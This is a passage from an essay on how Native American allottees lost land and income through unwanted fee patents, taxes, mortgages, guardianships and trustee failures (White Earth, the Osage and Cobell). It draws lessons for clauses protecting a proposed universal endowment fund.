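Owners were taxed even if they refused the patent. On the Pine Ridge Reservation in South Dakota, officials issued 682 patents that the owners had neither requested nor agreed to, and reported new patents to the tax authorities. The superintendent warned Peter Dillon, who had objected to his patent, that he would eventually lose the land if he did not pay the taxes, "whether you take the patent or not".

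### Tax exemption as property

Many owners believed these taxes were illegal, and the courts partly agreed. The main precedent came from Oklahoma, where Congress in 1908 lifted the ban on selling much of the Five Tribes' allotted land and made the released land taxable. About 8,000 Choctaws and Chickasaws sued to stop the state from taxing them. Under their agreement with the government, each had received 320 acres that would be tax-free for up to 21 years, as long as the original allottee kept the land. Owners could sell everything except a 160-acre homestead much sooner, in stages over five years.

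Oklahoma argued that the tax exemption was only an extra safeguard against losing the land, so it ended when the ban on sale ended. In *Choate v. Trapp* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, partly because the two protections had such different time limits. Congress could lift the ban, which restricted what owners could do. But the owners had given up their claims to the rest of the tribal land in return for the allotments, which made the exemption their property, and Congress could not cancel it any more than it could take back ten acres of the plot.

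An exemption that ends on sale also gives the owner a reason to keep the land. If a plot rents for $300 a year and the tax on it would normally be $60, the allottee keeps $300, but a buyer who had to pay the tax would keep only $240. But an owner could lose the exemption by asking for the power to sell. In *Sweet v. Schock* (1917), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Oklahoma to tax a Creek allottee's homestead because the Secretary of the Interior had granted her request to lift the restrictions on selling it.

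On most other reservations, a fee patent ended both protections at once. Morris Antelope, Anasta Smo and Philip Wildshoe, of the Coeur d'Alene Reservation in Idaho, refused the patents the government issued them in 1916. They also refused to pay tax, because their original trust documents had promised 25 years without it. In June 1920, the superintendent spent an afternoon arguing with Antelope, Smo and others who had refused. At Antelope's insistence, he wrote down his view that a year-long council of all the Indians in the United States would not change the law.

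Wildshoe hired a lawyer, and by the end of the year the Interior Department's chief legal officer had concluded that the owners were right. The government sued two Idaho counties on the owners' behalf, lost, and almost didn't appeal. A Justice Department official objected that a consent requirement would "subject the Interior Department to the will of the Indian".

The appeal succeeded. In *United States v. Benewah County* (1923), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the counties could not tax two of the owners for 1918 to 1920. Like the Supreme Court, it accepted that, without the owner's consent, Congress could lift a ban on sale but could not remove a tax exemption the owner already held. It therefore read the Burke Act as allowing a fee patent only if the owner applied for or agreed to it. Not every court adopted this reading; Porter's 1985 ruling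 upheld the patent that Clara Hudson had never requested.

### Why the Benewah ruling helped few owners

The Ninth Circuit emphasized that the two Coeur d'Alene owners had clearly refused their patents. The Indian Office turned this helpful fact into a near requirement, though most owners had not known that refusing would matter. Jennie Moeller of Pine Ridge had written to President Harding in 1922 to complain about a patent she had not applied for. The office's chief clerk replied that her land was taxable because she had accepted the patent without protest.

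William Larvie, also of Pine Ridge, had accepted his patent because officials advised him to take it and keep up with the taxes. When he tried to have it canceled, the office demanded evidence that he had protested. He succeeded after three years, but had to sue the county to recover his taxes, which he did in 1936. In Caddo County, Oklahoma, officials agreed to stop taxing owners who had protested, but only if they had written proof. The Kiowa superintendent knew that many owners had objected, but nobody had recorded their objections.

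Owners who had mortgaged their land to pay the tax could not use the ruling either, because Burke's Indian Office counted a mortgage as consent. By the time Congress allowed cancellations in 1927, only about 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 affected allotments could still be saved.

Owners who wanted refunds faced a similar problem. Isabelle Garden, an allottee on the White Earth Reservation, had paid tax on land that should have been exempt. In *County of Mahnomen v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government, which was suing for her, had to prove that she had paid involuntarily. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that if the Court presumed anything, it should presume compulsion, because she risked losing the land if she did not pay. Even a successful claim might not cover the whole loss. In *United States v. Lewis County, Idaho*, the Ninth Circuit sent one owner's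 case back to the trial court to decide whether she had consented to her patent. If she had not, the county would have to refund her taxes, but without interest.

Howard Fuller, a South Dakota attorney, had noticed the weakness within weeks of the *Benewah* decision. He thought the government had chosen a case with the easiest possible facts, and that the exemption should have lasted the full 25 years even for owners who accepted a patent. A clerk could have applied Fuller's rule by checking a date, while the Indian Office's rule required evidence of what an owner had said years before, usually to an official who had no reason to record it.

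In 1934 the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache tribal council asked the government to survey these losses and pay for all of them. Commissioner John Collier replied that many other reservations had suffered the same losses and that the total cost would be very high. An endowment's founders should not count on later compensation, because a mistake costs more to put right when it harms more people.

### A wealth tax on shares that pay no dividend

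Shares can also bring a tax bill without the cash to pay it. Suppose someone owns $100,000 of shares in companies that reinvest all their profits. The owner has no other income, the share price stays constant, and the state charges an annual tax of 2 percent on the shares' value. The owner could sell a few shares each year to pay the tax, or borrow the money at 18 percent, the rate on overdue taxes at the Kiowa agency. The table gives the value of the shares minus any debt. The last column is for an owner whose shares instead pay a 4 percent dividend.

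| Year | Sells shares to pay | Borrows to pay | Pays from dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $90,400 | $85,700 | $100,000 |
| 10 | $81,700 | $53,000 | $100,000 |
| 14 | $75,400 | less than nothing | $100,000 |

The owner with dividends pays the $2,000 tax and has another $2,000 a year to live on. Within 14 years, a 2 percent tax ruins the owner who borrows.

An owner who sells shares to pay the tax gets richer in dollars if the share price rises, but still loses 2 percent of the remaining shares each year and will have sold half the original shares after about 34 years. If the price instead halves after the state has calculated the tax, the owner must sell 4 percent of the shares to pay that year's bill.

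Someone with no other income could not pay this tax if they were banned from selling their shares. The simplest solution is to exempt the granted shares from taxes on their value and tax only the income they pay out. The state would lose revenue, perhaps a great deal if endowments were a large part of national wealth. But it could make up the difference by granting slightly fewer shares to begin with, which would not leave anyone with a bill they could not pay. The exemption should cover only the shares that came from the grant, or rich people would move their other wealth into the same accounts to avoid tax.

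### Store debts and mortgages

Congress tried to protect allotted land from old debts. According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's summary of laws from 1906, creditors could not seize an allotment for a debt the owner had taken on before receiving the fee patent. They also could not collect such debts from rent or sale proceeds from trust land unless the Secretary approved.

A storekeeper who had sold groceries on credit therefore could not ask a court for the land, but could wait until the owner had a patent and then ask for a new mortgage to cover the old debt. The Omaha merchant who got Mrs. Blackbird's property for one dollar went further and had her sign a deed. A law that only prevents seizure does little to protect owners who can still sign the property away.

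Mortgages were especially useful for deceiving people, because a small loan sounds less serious than a sale. *That So-Called Warranty Deed* (Peterson, 1983) describes land buyers at White Earth who told owners they were only borrowing a few dollars and then had them sign deeds. *Without Due Process* (YoungBear-Tibbetts, 1991) reports that government investigators there found few people had known whether they were signing receipts, mortgages, deeds or releases. A congressional subcommittee visiting the reservation met three blind women in one hut who were about to lose their home over a mortgage.

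An honest mortgage could help owners who wanted to improve their farms, but it was dangerous because a lender could take the whole plot over a debt worth a small part of it. Advances limited to a few years' income avoid this risk.

### Leases that amount to sales

The Dawes Act's ban on contracts at first prevented allottees from renting out their land. In 1891 Congress allowed leases by owners who could not work the land because of age or disability. These leases could last up to three years for farming or grazing and ten for mining. In 1900 Congress added "inability" as a reason and allowed farm leases of up to five years. The limits mattered because a long enough lease is almost the same as a sale. At a 5 percent discount rate, a 99-year lease paid in advance on land with a steady income transfers 99 percent of the land's value to the tenant, compared with 22 percent for a five-year lease.

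In a fast-growing economy, even a fairly short lease can be a bad deal for the owner if the rent is fixed. Suppose the market rent starts at $1,000 a year and rises by 25 percent annually. An owner who leases the land for five years at a constant $1,000 a year collects 61 percent of the market rent over that time. With a ten-year lease, the owner collects only 30 percent.

A tenant on a short lease, who may have to leave in five years, has little reason to build a barn or improve the soil. For shares in a fund, the equivalent of a lease would be a contract that left the shares in the owner's account but gave someone else the dividends, the growth in value or the votes. A ban on such contracts would hurt shareholders less than short leases hurt landowners, because shares don't depend on a tenant's improvements. A law that banned only transfers of the shares would still allow these contracts.

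### Inherited land

Under the 1902 law that let heirs sell inherited allotments, heirs could lose land they wanted to keep. According to a 1935 government report cited by the Indian Land Tenure Foundation, a single heir whom officials considered competent could demand the sale of the whole plot. If 16 heirs owned equal shares of land worth $3,200, one of them could force a sale to collect $200, and the other 15 would lose their rental income. Under a law of May 1908, the Secretary of the Interior could also sell a dead owner's land if he judged the heirs incompetent.

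Sometimes the government took inherited land for itself. On the Leech Lake Reservation in Minnesota, the Secretary of the Interior transferred 437 allotments, about 26,800 acres, to the Department of Agriculture for a national forest without the consent of all the heirs. The problem in each case was that several people owned one indivisible property, and somebody else could act for all of them.

### White Earth

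People lost land in all these ways on the White Earth Reservation, home of a band of the Chippewa, or Anishinaabeg. The reservation covered about 830,000 acres of northwestern Minnesota, some of it valuable pine forest. When Congress lifted the restrictions on allottees of mixed ancestry in 1906, buyers had already prepared deeds and mortgages for them to sign. Tribal and individual holdings eventually fell to about 57,000 acres, according to the Eighth Circuit's *Manypenny v. United States* (1991), a federal appeals court ruling on some of the resulting claims.

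Much of the later trouble arose because some officials and judges mistakenly thought the 1906 law had automatically turned these allottees' trust land into ordinary private property. Counties therefore taxed the land and took it when the owners did not pay. When an owner died, a county probate court, which settles estates, might appoint an administrator who sold the land. In 1915 an Interior Department lawyer advised that these estates were outside the department's authority, which left them to the county courts.

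In 1917 a federal appeals court ruled that the law could not end a trust without the owner's consent, but three years later the Minnesota Supreme Court assumed the opposite. If the trust was still in force, the counties had no right to tax the land and their courts had no power to sell it.

The federal government had begun suing buyers in 1910 and eventually brought about 1,600 cases to recover land, stop logging or clear titles. The cases covered about 142,000 acres, with land and timber worth more than $3.7 million. Peterson reports that the lumber companies paid a little over $70,000 in settlements.

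The illegal tax forfeitures went on for decades. An allottee named Zay Zah received a trust patent in 1927 and never asked for full title. Clearwater County taxed his land anyway, declared it forfeited in 1961 and, through the state, transferred it to the Stevens family in 1973. In 1977 the Minnesota Supreme Court decided that the land had been in trust all along, so the forfeiture was void and the land belonged to Zay Zah's heir.

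This decision cast doubt on titles across the reservation. Peterson, a former claims researcher for the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe, counted more than 900 claims on about 90,000 acres in 1983. YoungBear-Tibbetts reports about 1,300 validated claims, and the Eighth Circuit mentions more than 1,700 listed allotments covering over 100,000 acres. The White Earth Band's *WELSA*, an undated page from the office that processes the claims, reports 2,035 valid claims. The totals are based on different definitions, but they suggest that researchers kept finding more claims.

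Congress settled the matter with the *White Earth Reservation Land Settlement Act of 1985* (1986). The act lists the kinds of illegal transfer, including tax forfeitures during the trust period, sales by children and sales by administrators under state courts. It also covers cases in which a buyer acquired only some heirs' shares but claimed the whole plot. Congress declared all of these transfers valid from the day they happened. The current holders kept the land, and the original owners or their heirs received money.

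The payment was the land's value on the day of the loss, minus anything the owner had received for it, plus 5 percent compound interest until 1986. A plot worth $1,000 when a county took it in 1910 would bring about $40,800. If 64 heirs shared this equally, each would get about $640. The act left out any land that an adult of mixed ancestry had personally sold or mortgaged, so a family could lose its claim three generations later because of a mortgage.

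Many heirs wanted land, and their organization, Anishinaabe Akeeng, proposed a mix of compensation and land returns that would have let non-Native occupants stay for life. This seems a sensible compromise, since it would have spared current residents without making the loss permanent, but Congress and the state preferred to settle the titles at once.

Heirs' claims had clouded the titles to 100,000 acres, but some heirs who sued to recover their land lost. The Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their cases in 1991. The heirs could not sue the federal government because it had not agreed to be sued, and they could not sue the counties and landowners alone because the lower court had ruled that the case could not continue without the federal government.

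### Modern protections and their gaps

American law already protects some income from both the recipient and the recipient's creditors. In a spendthrift trust, a trustee holds property for someone who cannot sign away future payments, and most creditors cannot seize those payments in advance. The money generally loses this protection once the trustee pays it out, and courts commonly make exceptions for child support and taxes. In many states, people cannot shield their own property from creditors by putting it in such a trust, but this rule would not prevent a government grant.

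Social Security, the US public pension, has a similar rule, which Trammell and Ho mention as a precedent for limiting how much people could borrow against a basic income. Federal law bars recipients from assigning their future benefits and bars most creditors from seizing them, though the government can withhold money for some debts, including unpaid federal taxes. A lender can partly get around the ban by having the borrower authorize automatic withdrawals from the bank account that receives the benefits. The borrower has not formally assigned the benefits, but the lender is often paid first when they arrive.

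Private pensions have comparable protection, with an exception for court orders in a divorce. Workers with a 401(k), a common employer retirement account, can often borrow from it or cash it out when they change jobs. Some companies offer pensioners a lump sum in return for several years of their pension payments. In *Pension Advance Transactions* (2014), GAO described offers to its undercover investigator with effective interest rates of roughly 27 to 46 percent.

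Injury settlements have the protection most like an official's review of an allottee's sale. Someone with a serious injury may receive compensation in installments over decades, and companies offer to buy these payments for cash. Nearly every state requires a judge to find that the sale is in the seller's best interest. A buyer who skips this step owes a federal tax of 40 percent of the difference between the total payments and the price paid for them.

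Terrence McCoy investigated such sales in Baltimore for the Washington Post in *How companies make millions off lead-poisoned, poor blacks* (2015). The sellers included young adults whom lead paint had poisoned as children. Although a judge had to approve the sales, one woman sold payments totaling about $574,000 for less than $63,000, under a fifth of their present value of about $338,000.

Maryland law also required sellers to get independent professional advice. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, sued the buyer, Access Funding. The bureau alleged that the company steered sellers to a lawyer it was paying, who told them the deals needed little scrutiny, and that it advanced money to some sellers and then told them they had to complete the sale. The Otoe conspirators had used much the same method a century earlier, preparing the applications and leaving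 the applicants in debt. A judge who sees only the buyer's paperwork may be no better protection than a competency commission.

### Clauses for an endowment

For an endowment in the form of fund units, the following clauses would close most of these routes.

| Route of loss | Clause |
|---|---|
| Annual taxes | The state taxes only income from the units, and the fund withholds the tax before paying the owner |
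| Debts | No creditor may take units or future payments, and a basic amount stays protected in the owner's bank account |
| Mortgages and advances | Any pledge or sale of future payments is void, except a small emergency advance from the fund itself |
| Disguised leases | No contract may give someone else the income, growth or votes |
| Inheritance | If heirs receive units, each gets a separate holding that no other heir can sell |
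| Forced buyouts | Money paid for the units stays in the protected account until the fund reinvests it |
| Permission to sell | Permission to sell some units leaves the other protections in place |

The debt clause would make borrowing harder for people who own little else, because lenders who cannot take an endowment will lend them less or charge them more. Complete protection would also let a wealthy person ignore legitimate debts, so the clause should protect only enough capital to live on. Child support is the hardest exception to refuse. If every child also has an endowment, less child support is needed, and the fund could meet any remaining need by diverting part of the parent's income without taking any units.

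Declaring a contract void is not enough, because buyers made forbidden deals with allottees anyway. The fund's registry should not record prohibited transfers, and it should send payments only to the owner. It should also reverse mistaken transfers automatically, whether or not the owner protested, signed a receipt or paid a bill. Buyers could check the registry before paying, so few could claim they had been misled.

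The owner should get back the units themselves. If someone wrongly lost $20,000 of units that grew at 25 percent a year, the White Earth formula would pay about $32,600 after ten years, when the units would be worth about $186,000.

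## Choosing and supervising guardians and trustees

Even if nobody may sell or seize an endowment, someone has to keep its registry, invest the money and send out payments. Whoever does this work has power over owners who can't take their property elsewhere. American law mainly gives this kind of work to guardians and trustees. A court appoints a guardian to manage the property of someone it considers unable to manage it. A trustee is a person or body that holds property and must manage it for someone else's benefit. Both must act in the beneficiary's interest, keep the property separate from their own and account for the money. Allottees lost a great deal through guardians and trustees who had these duties.

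### Guardians in eastern Oklahoma

The 1908 act that made much of the Five Tribes' land saleable also gave Oklahoma's county courts control over the estates of many Native children. This was a large job because children had received allotments too. When Oklahoma became a state in 1907, about 60,000 of the roughly 100,000 people on the tribal rolls were minors, and some of them owned oil land.

A mostly white electorate chose the county judges. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs found that judges had appointed many guardians without considering their fitness. Each guardian needed a bond, another person's promise to cover losses, but some of the signers were insolvent. Some guardians were parents, a few of whom sold their children's land and spent the money. Others were bankers, merchants or land dealers, and some made guardianship a profession. One man was guardian in 31 cases covering more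 than 50 children, and in all but one case he bought the children's supplies from his own brothers.

Dana Kelsey, the federal superintendent for the Five Tribes, reported that people who wanted a child's land often controlled the choice of guardian. The guardian sold them the land for far less than it was worth, and both shared the profit. Other people had themselves or an employee appointed guardian, leased the land cheaply and sublet it, in some cases for many times the rent they paid.

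Addie Fasler, a Native girl of about 12, owned five allotments in 1907 because the rest of her family had died. A man named Mullen had occupied the land, about 1,000 acres, since allotment and was renting it out for about $2,500 a year. One judge rejected the proposed guardian and chose another, who went to court to recover the land. A rival guardian then appeared, whom another court had appointed at Mullen's request. An older judge ruled that only that other court had jurisdiction, so the job of recovering the land from Mullen fell to a guardian he had in effect picked.

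The most notorious case involved Ledcie Stechi, a Choctaw girl who inherited 20 acres in McCurtain County that turned out to contain oil. The Yankton Sioux writer Zitkala-Sa, also known as Gertrude Bonnin, investigated it in 1923. After oil was discovered, the girl's uncle gave up the guardianship under pressure, and a local bank owner, Jordan Whiteman, took over. Whiteman allowed the girl and her grandmother $15 a month in credit at a store. In 1922 he tried to sell ten of the oil-producing acres, appraised at $90,000, for $2,000. The sale failed and the allowance rose to $200 a month, but the two lived no better. In April 1923 a doctor found the child malnourished and ill with malaria. She recovered under treatment, and a federal employee placed her in a boarding school. Whiteman demanded her back, and she died that August.

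Her grandmother suspected poison, but an official statement quoted in Verified News Network's *Death of 7-year-old Ledcie Stechi highlights the injustice of the guardianship system* attributed the death to "starvation and neglect". The statement also said that the government was holding about $135,000 of her money and would have advanced reasonable sums to the guardian for her care. Most of her money was therefore apparently safe from Whiteman, but it didn't help her because only he was in a position to ask for it. The court then appointed a guardian for the grandmother, who was Ledcie's heir, over her protests.

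Some owners did need help, and abolishing guardianship would have left them to face buyers alone. In 1913 the Oklahoma Supreme Court ordered a guardian for two young Choctaw women who had been willing to sell land worth $40,000 for $850. Millie Naharkey owned oil land worth $150,000. According to federal charges that Zitkala-Sa reprinted, employees of an oil company abducted her shortly before she came of age, when her guardianship would end. They kept her from contacting her guardian and obtained a deed for $1,000.

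### Checking the figures on fees

Zitkala-Sa made her investigation with Matthew Sniffen of the Indian Rights Association and the attorney Charles Fabens. It took five weeks, according to the Broken Arrow Sentinel. Their 1924 report, *Oklahoma's Poor Rich Indians*, is still the main source for the scale of the abuse. Patrick Chura's summary for Project 1492 gives the report's most quoted figures: 14,000 probate cases examined, administrative charges as high as 70 percent, and more than 90 percent of Native people robbed or paid too little for their land. Chura also puts the number of professional guardians at 4,000.

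Reading 14,000 files in five weeks would mean 400 a day, too many for three people, so they must have relied partly on earlier work. The 70 percent figure is credible as an extreme. M.L. Mott, the attorney for the Creek Nation, had earlier compiled the costs of guardianship in the Creek counties. A selection of 33 of his entries shows how much those costs varied.

| Size of estate | Cases | Total handled | Total costs | Costs as a share |
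|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | 22 | $46,770 | $19,960 | 43% |
| $5,000 or more | 11 | $340,204 | $88,038 | 26% |
| All | 33 | $386,974 | $107,998 | 28% |

The highest charge was 90.5 percent, on an estate of $1,321.50. Elsewhere in the country, guardians usually charged between 2 and 6 percent. Mott may have picked bad cases, so 28 percent is not a reliable average. But in more than 4,300 other cases the guardian had filed no report or the file was missing, and those could have been worse.

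The 1924 figure of 90 percent is probably too high for the whole population. In 1913 about 33,000 members of the Five Tribes, a third of the total, still owned homesteads under federal restrictions. Grant Foreman, a Muskogee lawyer, had similarly estimated that fewer than one in ten still held a considerable part of their original allotment, but he meant only people of mixed ancestry whose land Congress had released from those restrictions. The 90 percent figure would be easier to defend if it included everyone who had ever been underpaid for a lease or an inherited plot.

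The number of guardianships is also uncertain. The Superintendent for the Five Civilized Tribes (1915) guessed that there had been at least 60,000, or 1,500 per county. This matches Kelsey's estimate of the number of minors, so the Superintendent may have assumed one case per child. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs later counted about 47,000 probate cases open at the start of one fiscal year. If 4,000 professional guardians had handled all of these, each would have had about 12, which is plausible.

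### Supervising the guardians

In 1913 Congress began paying for probate attorneys, government lawyers who watched over the estates of Native people in county courts. In January 1914 the county judges agreed to new rules, including one that required guardians to get the court's permission before spending a ward's money, except in an emergency. The superintendent reported a marked improvement by 1915.

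Active supervision could achieve a lot. In the year that began with 47,000 open cases, the attorneys issued 4,470 citations to delinquent guardians. As a result, courts removed or discharged 1,762 of them, and guardians filed 2,935 new bonds. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs claimed that the attorneys had prevented $1.5 million in losses, but the office had an interest in a high estimate, and removals are easier to count than prevented losses. But the attorneys began only 15 criminal cases that year, so a dishonest guardian risked little more than losing the position.

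By 1924 there were only eight attorneys. They appeared in 1,528 cases, compared with almost 19,000 in that earlier year, and removed 184 guardians. The workload had probably shrunk, because the tribal rolls had closed in the years before statehood and the youngest allottees were almost grown. But the Commissioner of Indian Affairs complained in 1924 that local courts were now declaring adults incompetent and appointing guardians for them too.

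The Meriam Report of 1928, published as *Problem of Indian Administration*, found the remaining attorneys nearly powerless. They had no money for court costs, and interviews with six of the nine found hardly any case in which they had gone to court over a fraud. When heirs sold inherited land, nobody could appeal the county judge's approval. Several judges thought they had done their duty if the seller knew which land was being sold and for how much.

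Local interests also undermined or removed officials who supervised guardians effectively. Kate Barnard, Oklahoma's elected commissioner of charities, intervened for about 3,000 orphans, most of them Native, and had many guardians removed. The state legislature cut off nearly all her department's funding. In 1914 Oklahoma's members of Congress spent five afternoons arguing against Mott's reappointment. The Secretary of the Interior replaced him, while praising him as honest and fearless. Historians faced pressure too. Angie Debo wrote a detailed account in the 1930s that named prominent Oklahomans, and the University of Oklahoma Press backed out of publishing it. Princeton's press published it in 1940.

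Publicity eventually helped, but by then most of the property was gone. The catalog entry for the House Committee on Indian Affairs' *Investigation of the administration of Indian affairs in the state of Oklahoma* (1924) says the House proposed these hearings wholly because of Zitkala-Sa and her colleagues' report. Four years later, the Meriam survey found that voters had elected better county judges, and that in one case local opinion had forced the indictment of a judge, guardians and attorneys who had looted an estate together.

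### The Osage and their headrights

When Congress allotted Osage land in 1906, the tribe avoided the mistake of dividing everything by keeping the oil, gas and other minerals underneath as common property. Each of the 2,229 people on the roll received a headright, an equal share in the income from those minerals. No single owner could sell the oil field, and no one's share depended on where their plot was. By the 1920s, oil had made the Osage some of the richest people in the world.

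The law protected the minerals much better than the income. Osage adults could receive their full income only if they had a certificate of competency. In 1912 Congress gave the county court authority over the estates of Osage minors and of adults judged incompetent. According to the website Osage Culture, the court chose guardians from among local white lawyers and businessmen, and even children with living parents had to have one.

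A law regulating the payments (U.S. Congress, 1921) limited an adult without a certificate to $1,000 a quarter and had the Secretary of the Interior invest the rest. But if the adult had a guardian, the guardian received the income. In *Wright v. Lamb* (1924), the Oklahoma Supreme Court held that the $1,000 limit bound only the Secretary, not the county court, so a judge could let a guardian spend much more. In 1925 the average headright paid about $3,350 a quarter, or $13,400 a year. Before taxes, the 1921 law and its 1925 replacement would have divided that income as follows:

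| Osage adult with one headright | 1921 law | 1925 law |
|---|---|---|
| Has a certificate | $13,400 to the owner | $13,400 to the owner |
| No certificate or guardian | $4,000 to the owner, $9,400 invested by the Secretary | The same, unless the owner asks for all of it |
| Has a guardian | $13,400 to the guardian | $4,000 to the guardian or owner, $9,400 invested by the Secretary |

A guardian who skimmed 30 percent of this income under the 1921 law would have taken about $40,000 in ten years. The owner would still have held the headright, and the tribe would still have owned the oil left in the ground. Protecting an endowment's principal does not protect the income its owner lives on.

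Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee woman, inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband. At the 1925 rate, they paid about $20,000 a year. Her guardian, L.T. Hill, told her she had no money and sometimes lent her $1.50 or $2.50. He made her shop at his own store and pay full price for faded blankets with holes in them. He also bought her a Packard and charged her $2,750 for eight months of gasoline, which his father-in-law sold. The county judge, Sturgill, approved the bill. At about 25 cents a gallon, $2,750 would have bought 11,000 gallons, enough to drive 110,000 miles at 10 miles per gallon.

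When Roberts moved in with her parents in another county, Hill seized the car and her household goods and published a notice warning people not to give her credit. After her baby became ill, Hill refused to send money for a doctor, and the child died. By the time Roberts's case came to court in November 1923, Sturgill had left the bench and was representing Hill. The new judge, who reportedly owed his appointment to Sturgill, dismissed the case within half an hour. Zitkala-Sa attended the hearing but learned much of the rest of the story from Roberts and her family. She also visited Roberts to check the claim that she was insane, and found her very intelligent, though unable to read.

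Osage wealth also gave people a motive for murder. An Osage owner without a certificate could not sell a headright, but it passed to heirs at death, and the heirs did not have to be Osage. A white man who married into an Osage family could hope to inherit several headrights if his wife's relatives died before she did. Mollie Burkhart lost her mother and sisters within a few years. Her husband, Ernest, was helping his uncle, the rancher William Hale, to have members of her family killed, and both men later went to prison. The federal government was supposed to be the Osage's guardian, but according to Marketplace's *How government-mandated “guardianship” enabled the Osage murders* (2023), its Bureau of Investigation acted only after tribal leaders asked for help and paid the Justice Department $20,000.

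### What the 1925 law fixed

U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend the Act of Congress of March 3, 1921* (1925) dealt with many of these abuses. Guardians had 30 days to submit a full account under oath and return whatever they held beyond $4,000 a year for each adult and $2,000 for each child. The Secretary could sue those who did not settle. Guardians also needed written approval from both the county court and the federal superintendent to spend money, and the court could not appoint a new guardian for most Osage without the Secretary's consent. The Secretary could also pay the owner directly instead of the guardian.

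The law let adults without certificates or guardians avoid supervision by asking for their entire income. The Secretary could refuse only if a hearing showed they were wasting it. This put more of the burden of proof on the official than the competency tests had. The Secretary also needed an adult's approval before investing that adult's money.

The inheritance rules were weaker. A person convicted of killing an Osage could no longer inherit from the victim, but this had no effect without a conviction. The law also barred non-Indians from inheriting headrights from people of at least half Osage ancestry, except for husbands and wives in existing marriages. This removed the motive for future suitors, but someone already married to an Osage, as Ernest Burkhart was, could still inherit if he escaped conviction. In 1978 Congress limited what non-Osages could inherit to income for their own lifetime.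 Ending each share when its owner dies, the rule suggested earlier for including newborns, would also remove the motive to kill for it, because nobody could inherit it.

The $1,000 limit was another weakness. The Bureau of Indian Affairs (2005) still classified an adult's quarterly income above $1,000 as "surplus funds" for the agency to hold unless the Secretary released it. By then $1,000 bought less than a tenth of what it had in the 1920s, so the once generous limit could keep people from most of their own money.

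### The federal government's missing accounts

The 1925 law left the Osage more dependent on the Interior Department, which also collected rent and royalties for owners of trust land around the country. The department's officials had less to gain from cheating owners than a county guardian did. But they kept poor records, and the owners had no practical way to find out what they were owed. In 1928 the Meriam survey observed that officials often kept owners uninformed about their own property to save themselves the trouble of explaining. At the Yuma agency, nobody kept a central record of leases. Finding out whether a tenant had paid a fair rent meant searching every owner's file, so favoritism or bribery could easily have gone unnoticed.

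In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Tribe, sued the government on behalf of several hundred thousand account holders. The suit at first sought an accounting, meaning a record of what the government had collected for each person and where the money had gone. Without one, an owner who received $80 could not tell whether the tenant had paid $80 or $800. In 1999 the trial court ruled that the government had breached its duty. In 2008 it concluded that a full accounting was impossible with the money Congress was willing to spend.

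The parties settled in December 2009 for $3.4 billion. Congress approved the agreement a year later, and it became final in November 2012, according to the Interior Department's *Program History*. Most account holders received $1,000 for the missing accounting, regardless of how much they had lost. Many also received a payment for mismanagement, based on the activity in their accounts. The settlement could only roughly compensate people for their losses, because nobody could calculate the exact amounts without the records.

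The rest of the settlement was the $1.9 billion fund to buy fractional shares from owners who chose to sell. At a U.S. Senate hearing, officials said about 243,000 owners held nearly 3 million shares, an average of 12 each. An account that receives a few cents a year costs almost as much to maintain as one that receives thousands of dollars, so fractionation made the government's poor bookkeeping worse. The program returned three million acres to tribes, according to the Interior Department's *Three Million Acres of Land Returned to Tribes*.

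The program could spend up to 15 percent of the fund, or $285 million, on administration. It spent $149.8 million, just under 8 percent, according to *Land consolidation back on the agenda for Indian Country* (2024). After setting aside up to $60 million for scholarships, it had about $1.7 billion for the owners, or roughly $560 an acre. The sales gave individuals cash and simplified ownership, but ended the sellers' claims to future rent.

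The purchases did not stop the remaining plots from splitting. More than a decade after the settlement, NOTUS's *An ‘Egregious’ Backlog* reported 48,000 unresolved inheritance cases at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, with some families waiting for generations. An honest trustee can still fail people by being slow, especially when they can't switch to another trustee.

### Who chose the trustee

The Oklahoma and Osage guardianships had the same basic flaw. People who profited from wards' losses chose the guardians and influenced the judges who were supposed to supervise them, and wards had no one else to complain to. According to Verified News Network's *Native rights advocates sounded the alarm on dying children*, Warren Moorehead, who then served on the federal Board of Indian Commissioners, thought judges, bankers and storekeepers had little reason to reform a system that also made money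 for them.

The Cobell case fits this pattern less well, because few federal officials got rich from the missing records, but it shows that a trustee can have a conflict of interest without stealing anything. The Interior Department answered to Congress, which saved money every year it did not pay for proper accounts, and account holders were too small a part of the electorate for this to hurt its members politically. The government also used its lawyers to defend itself against the people whose money it held.

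Finding people incompetent made it easier to deny them a choice of trustee. Chura reports that courts often treated the discovery of oil on someone's land as evidence of incompetence. Harris (2024) traces similar practices to colonial New England and argues that American governments repeatedly stretched the legal category of disability to take resources from Native and Black people. An endowment for everyone would be safer if people could lose control of the income only on medical evidence, and if the size of their holding played no part in the decision.

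### The arithmetic of fees

Even an honest trustee can be expensive. Suppose a trustee charges a fraction f of a fund every year and the owner reinvests all the income. After t years, the owner has (1 − f)^t of what the fund would have been worth without the fee. The table shows the share lost to fees.

| Annual fee | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
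| 0.5% | 5% | 12% | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 3% | 26% | 53% | 78% |
| 10% | 65% | 93% | 99% |

These percentages are the same whether the investments grow at 4 percent or 25 percent a year. The fee affects someone living on the income sooner. If a fund pays 4 percent a year and the trustee takes 1 percent of its value, the owner loses a quarter of that income in the first year.

Percentage fees also work badly in a fast-growing economy. A trustee who charges 1 percent a year on a $20,000 account receives $200. If the investments grow at 25 percent a year, the fee will be more than eight times as high after ten years, even though the account takes no more work to manage. It would be better to limit fees to the trustee's actual costs, or to a flat amount per account that rises with wages.

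A cap on individual guardians' fees would be hard to enforce for small estates. Five percent of a $2,000 estate is $100, which may not pay for a year of honest work. This could partly explain the high charges in Mott's figures. A single fund with millions of identical accounts avoids the problem by spreading its costs across them.

A fee cap also does not limit the largest source of profit, which is a secret share of the buyer's gain when a guardian sells land for less than it is worth. If Whiteman had sold Ledcie Stechi's ten acres at their appraised value of $90,000, a 5 percent commission would have been $4,500. The planned sale at $2,000 would have given the buyer a gain of $88,000, and a guardian who secretly received half of that would have made $44,000.

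### Comparing the remedies

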